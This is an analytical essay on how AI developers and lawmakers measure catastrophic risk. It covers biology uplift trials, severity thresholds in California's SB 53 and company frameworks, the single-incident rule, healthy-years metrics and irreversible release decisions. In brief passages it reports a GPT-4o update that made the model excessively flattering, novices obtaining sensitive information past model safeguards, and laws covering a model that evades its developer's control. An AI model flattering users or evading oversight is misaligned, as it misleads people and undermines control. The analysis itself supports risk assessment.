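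*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. It used the term broadly, to include comparisons with existing technology such as web search. It argued that showing that a model gives out dangerous information proves little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere, and concluded that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. Requiring evidence of marginal risk is sound, because a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question does not by itself show that the chatbot is dangerous.

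Developers can understate their combined effect if each one discounts the uplift that the others' models already provide. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and access to any one of them raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1.6%. Withdrawing one model would change nothing, because novices would switch to one of the other four. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the models together have made success 16 times as likely. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, would instead assign each company a fifth of the increase, or 0.3 percentage points.

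Each company reasons correctly about what would happen if it alone stopped. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lawmaker, who can require all five companies to add safeguards at once. A marginal argument can therefore justify one company's decision to release a model, but it can't show that the resulting level of risk is acceptable. Showing that requires continuing to measure risk against a fixed baseline.

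### Trials of plans and knowledge

Most published trials compare people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone. Anthropic says it measures a model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative. An internet-only control group fits Google's baseline better than OpenAI's 2021 baseline, since researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, is the clearest case of a company quantifying uplift. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's was the only human uplift trial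 the institute listed in its July 2025 comparison of seven developers.

*Primers • Claude 4* summarizes the results as average scores of 25% without Claude and 63% with it, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, the highest at which Anthropic had said it would consider the risk acceptable, but the company thought the result too close to the limit to be reassuring. It then switched on stronger safeguards, which it described as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

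Anthropic was right not to rely on the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. A score of 63% would give a ratio of more than 5 if the control group's true average were 12%, the bottom of its range, but only about 1.7 if it were 38%. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so if a control group scored above 36%, no model could reach 2.8, however good it was. A limit on the difference in scores could also become unreachable, but only if the control group scored much higher.

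A score on a written plan also doesn't measure the probability that the plan would succeed. A plan with 63% of the points might fail every time because of one missing step, or a determined person might fix its gaps along the way. The trial can show that a model helps people find and organize information, but not whether they could carry out what they wrote.

The amount of help also depended on who was asking. Anthropic had an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spend two days exploring biological weapons design with the same model. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but concluded that the model was unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree.

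Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of knowledge in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

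The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the novices didn't know how to get the best from the models. Uplift therefore depends partly on the users, and it can rise as people learn to use a model, even if the model doesn't change. The trial had weaknesses, including that participants knew which group they were in and that a few found test questions online, but those alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

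### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where an AI system raises a beginner's practical skills to the point where they can competently perform a complex technical task. A better plan or exam score doesn't count under this definition.

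The largest test of practical skill took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work alone on tasks that imitate the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

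Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79 and the difference is −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. By a rough calculation, the interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points.

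Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the huge effect that many experts expected, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

Some results from individual tasks suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. The difference of 13.5 percentage points means about one extra success for every seven people, although the ratio is only 1.25. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated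 uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The laboratory trial used models from the same period as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices with AI were more than four times as accurate as those without it. Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from differences in the tasks. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

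The models' mistakes also seem to explain some of the lack of uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a new analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND. One task required people to choose the right materials and method before starting work by hand. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correct materials and that 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But the participants' notebooks showed that at most 29 had used a combination that could have worked. If 29 had, the success rate among them was 41%.

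This matters for the future because advice is easier to improve than hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience was never a strong barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

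The internet group's results give that argument some support. More than half of its members learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, a much higher share than the researchers had expected. Uplift can be low because a task is too hard even with help, or because people can already do it without help. In the second case, a company that looks only at uplift will miss an existing danger that would concern a public health official.

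Even a perfect result from this trial would not be an estimate of harm. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and get help from each other. METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial, concluded that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

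Uplift trials are also slow. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each new model. That would help, but companies would still often be judging a new model by the uplift from an old one.

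### Trials with experts

Novice trials provide little direct evidence about whether AI helps skilled people make something new. Anthropic studies this by testing biologists who have doctorates but no background in weapons. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a test that gave them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

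The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, so every participant with either model would have failed if they had followed their protocol exactly. The 35% reduction between models might still be substantial uplift for someone who could spot and repair the remaining errors.

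Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. The results are also noisy. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures in an earlier trial, one fewer than people with its successor, Opus 4.6, although the two trials gave participants different numbers of days. Anthropic writes that it measures uplift against the tools of 2023, but its control group had the internet and no AI. That is probably a weaker baseline than the best models of 2023, so the comparison may overstate uplift by the company's own definition. A comparison with the Opus 4.6 group is closer to a test of marginal risk, since it shows what a new model adds for people who already have a good one.

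In a second trial, which had no control group, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic looked at the best plan instead of the average. It would have been concerned if even one plan had been both credible and heavily dependent on the model, but none was. Looking at the best plan makes sense when a single success could be disastrous, because an average can hide one very capable person. But a trial with ten participants will usually miss an ability that only one person in 50 could draw out of the model.

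These trials also exposed a problem with the threshold's wording. Anthropic acknowledged that the phrase "significantly help", read literally, already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models because they make experts more productive. The company had intended something closer to constant access to a world-leading specialist. In May 2026, it changed the threshold for novel weapons to require that a model functionally replace scarce experts.

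The new wording is clearer, and it sets a higher threshold than a literal reading of the old wording did. In a later system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It then found, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Both judgments can be true, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. An assessment of whether the danger has grown should therefore consider the measured uplift as well as whether a model has crossed the threshold.

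Even well-measured uplift doesn't translate directly into the chance of a disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the 153-person trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood would double, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of it originally and AI multiplied their share by five while leaving the rest unchanged.

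## Deaths, money and people affected as the unit

Companies and lawmakers also need to decide how severe the harm must be for an attacker's uplift to matter. Most express this as a number of people killed or injured, or as an amount of monetary damage.

### The bars in force

California's Senate Bill 53 has the most widely copied definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes in full. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without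 meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026, and its definition now closely follows California's.

Company bars vary much more. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on attacks that could kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. By December, the company was quoting California's definition, with its bar of 50 people. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, has no numerical bar. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, describes its worst cyber outcomes without giving figures.

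| Law or framework | People | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
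| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Thousands" dead or gravely injured | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | No separate figure | Refers to "events" |
| Google, "severe" and "significant" harm | No figure | No figure | Not stated |
| Meta, cyber outcomes | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" | Not for scams |
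| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Not stated |

The lowest and highest thresholds differ by about five orders of magnitude. The World Health Organization has counted about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19, which is 140,000 times California's 50. It also estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, including uncounted cases and indirect effects, which would be 300,000 times California's 50.

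The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because the COVID-19 bar applies only to its threshold for novel weapons. Its threshold for known weapons refers to "catastrophic damages" without a number. But the high bar leaves a gap in the policy as written. Suppose a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team needs to design a new pathogen, and the pathogen would probably kill 100,000 people. Neither threshold would cover this case, because the known-weapons one concerns people with basic technical backgrounds and the pathogen would kill too few people to meet the novel-weapons one. Anthropic's existing filters might well still stop some of the team's requests.

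OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. It defends the higher bar as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many harms below that bar. This division is reasonable if the other work does cover them. Similarly, Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats as an example, and Anthropic puts California's numbers in its compliance document instead.

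Small differences in wording can matter as much as the numbers. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and severely injuring about 50. If an AI model had provided expert-level help, the attack would have exceeded California's threshold, which adds the dead and the seriously injured together, but not the figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers only deaths. OpenAI introduces that figure with the word "including", so the company could still treat such an attack as a systemic risk, though the figure would not require it to.

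Google's terms are harder to apply. Its upper tier of capability thresholds concerns severe harm, and its lower tier, added in April 2026, concerns harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework's glossary gives no figure for either word. An outsider can't tell which tier a chemical attack with 200 deaths would fall in, and two Google employees might disagree about it.

### The implied price of a life

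A threshold that can be met by either deaths or financial losses implies an exchange rate between them. California treats $1 billion in lost property as equivalent to 50 deaths, or $20 million per death.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't imply an exact price per death because its figures are vague: "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The smallest natural readings, 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, give $100 million per death. With 9,000 deaths and $200 billion, the price would be about $22 million. With 2,000 deaths and $900 billion, it would be $450 million.

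US regulators also put a dollar value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. They base it on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, or the extra wages they demand to accept a small increase. It isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million, in 2024 prices, to decide whether measures such as safer roads are worth their cost. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard figure was $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million in 2024 prices.

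The next table applies each price to a hypothetical cyberattack that costs its victims $50 billion and kills nobody. The table includes a template liability bill written for lawmakers by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would count 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic.

| Source of the price | Implied or stated price per death | Deaths equivalent to $50 billion |
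|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute bill | $10 million | 5,000 |
| Department of Transportation | $13.7 million | 3,650 |
| California and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | $20 million | 2,500 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, smallest reading of both figures | $100 million | 500 |

A high implied price per death makes financial harm count for less. At $100 million per death, an attacker has to destroy seven times as much wealth as the Department of Transportation would consider equivalent to one death.

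The thresholds also imply a weight for injuries relative to deaths. California counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the Future of Life Institute's bill treats five serious injuries as equal to one death. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5% of a death and a "critical" one at 59.3%. California's choice is hard to justify as a measure of suffering, but it lets people decide whether an incident was catastrophic without waiting to see which of the injured survive.

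These prices deserve little weight, because a legislature that wrote "50 people or $1 billion" probably chose two round numbers that each sounded catastrophic. The exchange rate also applies only at the thresholds. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither condition of California's law. At the Department of Transportation's price, the deaths are equivalent to $548 million, which brings the total to about $1.45 billion. An attack that destroyed $1.1 billion in property and hurt nobody would count under the law, even though its total is well below that.

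Lawmakers could fix this by combining the two kinds of harm into a single score. They may not have done so partly because they would have to state a price per death openly.

### What this means for financial cyberattacks

The gap between the two money bars matters most for cyberattacks, because they can cause huge losses without killing anyone. In 2017, Russian military hackers launched the NotPetya attack against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, which is ten times California's bar but only 5% of the $200 billion bar. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which is enough to pass California's bar but less than 1% of the higher one.

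Under the Preparedness Framework, an attack that caused only financial damage would have to cost at least $200 billion, 20 times as much as NotPetya, to count as severe. At the Department of Transportation's dollar value per death, that is equivalent to about 14,600 deaths, but 2,000 deaths would be enough to meet the same definition.

There are arguments for discounting financial harm relative to deaths. A company can rebuild its network and an insurer can compensate it, while nobody can compensate the dead. In a theft, the thief gains part of what the victims lose, so society as a whole loses less than the sum stolen. Very large financial losses can also cause deaths, for example if hospitals close, in which case the threshold for deaths might cover them. These arguments support some discount, but not obviously a factor of seven, and OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the ratio.

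California sets a low bar for severe financial harm, but its definition limits which losses and which cyberattacks count. The law defines property to include intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency would presumably count, but revenue that a factory lost while its computers were down might not. More importantly, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If the Bybit thieves had used an AI model as an expert assistant and made the decisions themselves, the theft would not have met California's definition, even though the same amount of help with a chemical weapon could have. The cyber category in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader because it includes lowering the barriers for human attackers.

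In practice, OpenAI acts on cyber capabilities before they threaten $200 billion in losses. Its High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to attacks, and OpenAI's stated concern is that such models would increase the volume of existing attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the severity bar, because whether more attacks add up to hundreds of billions of dollars depends on the period, which the bar doesn't specify. An extra $20 billion a year in losses would take ten years to reach $200 billion.

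### What the single-incident rule leaves out

California's single-incident rule avoids the need to choose a period over which to count harm, but it excludes harm that reaches people one at a time, however many people it reaches.

Fraud is the simplest example. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI models doubled the total, the extra losses would be more than 16 times California's monetary threshold, but probably no single scam would come near it. Meta instead adds up the losses of many victims. One of its catastrophic outcomes is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". Political manipulation also works person by person. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating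 mass persuasion as a critical risk in April 2025.

The most troubling candidates involve mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

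These are signs that OpenAI detected in users, not harms that ChatGPT caused. Many people in crisis would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else to talk to. In a US government survey covering 2023, about 12.8 million adults, or one in 20, reported having seriously considered suicide in the past year. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure, and that small differences in method could change the figures a lot.

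The figures do show how many vulnerable people one model can reach. As a hypothetical example, if a conversation with the chatbot decided whether one in 100,000 of those 1.2 million people lived or died each week, it would decide the fate of 12 people a week, or about 620 a year. If the chatbot caused those deaths, the yearly total would be more than 12 times the number California's bar requires, but none would count because each would be a separate incident. OpenAI's percentages are equally consistent with the chatbot saving those 620 people. Only a study that compares similar people with and without the chatbot, or with different versions of it, could show whether it causes or prevents deaths.

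### The case for the rule

The most practical argument for counting single incidents is that investigators can find out what the model did, which gives lawmakers good reason to attach legal duties to such events. After an explosion or a cyberattack, investigators can examine logs, equipment and messages. When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the person may also have been ill, lonely or in debt, and examining that one death cannot settle how much the chatbot contributed.

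A second argument is that the rule keeps attention on disasters. More than a billion people use AI, so a bar of 50 deaths a year would be far too low for harms that add up across users. A product with a billion users would reach it by raising each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 20 million. Every large carmaker's vehicles are involved in more than 50 deaths a year, and the same is presumably true of the products of every large maker of ladders or swimming pools. If a threshold meant for pandemics also covered such harms, a safety team could spend most of its time on them. Consumer protection, product liability and medical regulation already deal with such dangers, although none of those laws was written for chatbots.

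The third argument concerns shared exposure to one disaster. Compare a product that kills 1,000 people a year in unrelated accidents with a weapon that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 100,000 people in one city. Both average 1,000 deaths a year. But the toll from unrelated accidents would usually stay between about 940 and 1,060, so hospitals, insurers and governments could plan for it. Nobody can keep enough hospital beds empty for the attack on the city. Many of its victims would die because everyone needed help at once, and the city would lose nurses, engineers and officials too. Regulators of dams and chemical plants account for this by using curves of frequency against deaths to allow large accidents less often than small ones.

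Scattered harm also gives people time to respond. A company can change its product after the first few hundred deaths, but a single disaster may give no such warning. This seems the strongest reason to give single large events special treatment, though it is an argument about speed and early warning, and a slow harm that nobody notices gives no warning either.

### The case against it

California's threshold counts deaths per incident, so it gives no weight to a person who dies alone, even though that death is as serious as one in a disaster. A model that contributed to a separate incident with 49 deaths every month would contribute to 588 deaths a year without ever reaching the threshold, while a single incident with 51 deaths would reach it.

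The attribution argument is also weaker than it looks, because public health researchers regularly attribute harm that they can't trace in any single case. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attack. No doctor could tell whether a given patient would have had a heart attack without it, but trials and medical records established the effect, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004. In *The Lancet* the following year, David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A regulator who counted only incidents that could be individually traced to the drug would have missed all of these cases. AI companies are in some ways better able to find such effects than drug companies were, because they can compare versions of a model across millions of users.

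Harms from AI are also hard to treat as unrelated accidents. People fall off ladders for many different reasons, but thousands of people who get bad advice from a chatbot may all have got it from the same model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing the update within days. If a similar update harmed otherwise unconnected people in 50 countries, one company's decision would have exposed them all. This kind of shared exposure is supposed to justify special treatment for disasters.

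California's definition doesn't specify what counts as one incident. A computer worm that enters 10,000 companies could be one incident or 10,000. The same question arose in insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two planes meant two occurrences under its insurance, which would have doubled the maximum payment of about $3.5 billion. Many of the insurers argued for one. Juries decided differently for different insurers because they had agreed to different wording, and the maximum payment came to about $4.6 billion. Reinsurance contracts often avoid the problem with an hours clause, which treats all losses from the same storm within a period such as 72 hours as a single event.

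An AI law could borrow the idea and define an incident by a common cause within a set period. Two bills have taken a similar approach. SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's bill would measure harm either per event or over a period.

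A cumulative bar would have to be higher than the bar for a single event. If it were set at 1,000 deaths a year, a product with a billion users would reach it by adding one in a million to each user's yearly risk of death. That is still a small risk, but many regulators already take risks of that size seriously.

A threshold based on deaths would also have to account for benefits, because a product that causes scattered deaths may prevent others. According to the US road safety agency, airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, but saved many thousands of lives over the same period. Counting only the deaths they caused would have made airbags look like a hazard, but manufacturers would have had no reason to fix them if only the net effect had counted. Regulators kept airbags and required better designs. The same approach would suit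 a chatbot that comforts most people in distress but endangers a few.

On balance, the single-incident rule is a sensible way to decide which risks need a frontier safety framework's most drastic measures, such as halting development, but it is a poor guide to which risks are large. A company or legislature that uses it to decide on those measures needs another rule for harms that share a cause and add up across incidents. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include one.

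### Counting healthy years instead of deaths

Public health agencies often measure harm in healthy years lost, which they call disability-adjusted life years. The calculation adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill or disabled, with each of the latter multiplied by a weight between 0 for perfect health and 1 for a state as bad as death:

healthy years lost = years lost to early death + (years of disability × weight)

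Suppose one chemical attack kills 60 elderly people who would each have had 15 more healthy years. Another kills 20 young people who would each have had 60 more, and leaves 500 survivors with damaged lungs for 40 years, with each of those years counted as 0.3 of a healthy year lost. The first attack destroys 60 × 15 = 900 healthy years, and the second destroys 20 × 60 + 500 × 40 × 0.3 = 7,200. The second attack destroys eight times as many healthy years with a third of the deaths, but only the first would exceed a threshold of 50 deaths.

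The choice also affects Anthropic's COVID-19 comparison. The disease mostly killed older people, and one study of 81 countries found that those who died lost about 16 years of life on average. Seven million deaths would therefore amount to 112 million lost years. A pathogen that mostly killed young adults, with an average loss of 60 years, would cause the same total loss with fewer than 2 million deaths. Anthropic refers only to "consequences", so its threshold could cover deaths, years of life lost or the economic cost, which the International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 at nearly $14 trillion through 2024.

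Measuring harm in healthy years lost also gives some weight to mental illness, which a count of deaths leaves out unless it is fatal. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main international source of these weights, gives acute schizophrenia a weight of about 0.78. If a chatbot prolonged a psychotic episode by one month for 1% of the 560,000 users in OpenAI's estimate, the result would be 5,600 months of illness and a loss of about 360 healthy years, roughly as many as nine deaths at 40 years each. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows that a nonfatal harm can count for more than zero without being enormous.

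Many people object to measuring harm in healthy years because it makes an older or disabled person's death count for less. In 2003, the Environmental Protection Agency published an analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and the agency abandoned it after a public outcry. A developer could avoid this objection by counting deaths equally and using healthy years only for injuries. That would at least be better than treating every serious injury as a death or leaving injuries out.

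### When the count includes everyone

A severity bar is a minimum, so it doesn't distinguish between harms above it. An attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 billion both exceed California's bar. Counting deaths would distinguish them, but the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that even a death count is a badly flawed measure of the largest catastrophes.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

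With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add 82 million deaths. Measured in deaths, the first difference is 99 times the second. Parfit considered the second difference greater because civilization is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If humanity survives, most of its history may still lie ahead.

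The reversal holds even if humanity lasts only another 10,000 years. If 100 million people were born each year over that period, they would number a trillion, more than 120 times the present population. Even if the survivors of the first war had only a 50% chance of recovering to that level, killing them would prevent 500 billion future lives on average.

Most people don't initially share Parfit's view. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber gave volunteers a version of his comparison, and fewer than a quarter judged extinction uniquely bad in the way Parfit did. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that many people disagree with Parfit because they aren't thinking about the future, rather than because they reject his reason.

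Others reject this reason. They hold that a person who never exists has lost nothing, so the missing trillion are not victims and the count of deaths was right. They can still think extinction is especially bad, for instance because it would end every project and tradition that living people care about, but not because of the number of future lives it would prevent.

The disagreement matters to a company choosing a unit when one capability could kill billions but would almost certainly leave survivors, and another carries a small chance of killing everyone. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so on a count of deaths it ranks below a 10% chance of killing 1 billion, which amounts to 100 million. On Parfit's view, the 1% chance of extinction is far worse, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

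## Reversibility as the unit

Parfit's point about rebuilding also applies to smaller disasters. People can repair some losses but not others, and a company could rank capabilities by whether the losses each one could cause are repairable.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

A harm can be irreversible for the victim, as death always is and blindness often is. It can be irreversible for society if a country or the whole world never regains what it lost. A decision can also be irreversible if nobody can take it back, even if it has not yet caused any harm.

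The usual AI example of an irreversible decision is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Once other people have copies, the developer can't recall them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

| Case | Can the victims recover? | Can society recover? | Can anyone take back the decision that led to it? |
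|---|---|---|---|
| A death caused by a faulty product | No | Yes | Yes, for future customers, if the maker can recall the product |
| A hospital network that criminals lock and technicians restore | Mostly | Yes | Partly, if the criminals hand over the key |
| A contagious pathogen that escapes | Survivors often can | Probably, but perhaps not from the worst pathogens | No |
| A lost democracy | Some live to see it return | Sometimes | Not by voting, if free elections have ended |

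A cyberattack can cause permanent harm even when the damage to the network is reversible. In May 2021, criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service. They handed over the key for free within a week, but restoring nearly everything still took about four months. If a patient died because of a delayed scan, that harm was permanent even though the health service recovered.

Societies have recovered from past pandemics, but the pathogen often stays. Descendants of the 1918 influenza virus still circulate. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and it took 184 years from the first vaccine.

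The loss of a democracy is harder to classify because people may not know for decades whether it is permanent. Chile regained its democracy after almost 17 years of dictatorship, while the Roman Republic never came back. Someone living under either regime in its fifth year could not have been sure whether the earlier form of government would return.

How irreversible a release decision is depends on how a company releases a model as well as on what the model can do. A company can withdraw access to a model with knowledge of virology if it runs only on the company's servers, but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI partly recognizes this in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new assessment, and testers who expect the weights to be published should try retraining the model for harmful tasks, as an attacker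 could.

### Why it can pay to wait

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of a natural area, which may turn out to have been more valuable untouched. Their argument holds even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk, as long as they might later learn something that would change the decision.

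Suppose that releasing an AI model brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2, however, the model proves harmful and costs 60 in the second period instead. By the start of that period, the company will know whether it is harmful. It has three possible plans:

- Release now and withdraw the model if it proves harmful: 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 18.
- Release now with no way to withdraw it: 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6.
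- Wait one period and release only if the model is harmless: 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Without intervention, both kinds of immediate release would have the same expected harm, 0.2 × 60 = 12, so an analyst who compared only expected harm would treat them alike. The analyst might also approve the irreversible release, because its value of 6 is better than the 0 from never releasing the model. But waiting is worth 8, so the company should wait unless it can withdraw the model, in which case it should release at once.

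Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value". In this example it is 8, because learning the truth raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8. A company that waited but learned nothing would do best never to release, since a release in the second period alone would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.

The comparison between an irreversible release and waiting is simpler than it looks. Call the probability of harm p and the cost L:

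release now − wait = [10 + 10(1 − p) − pL] − 10(1 − p) = 10 − pL

The company gets the possible second-period gain under either plan, so it cancels out. Waiting gives up a gain of 10 and avoids an expected loss of pL, so it is better whenever pL exceeds 10. At a 20% probability of harm, waiting is better whenever the loss exceeds 50. At a loss of 60, it is better whenever the probability exceeds one in six.

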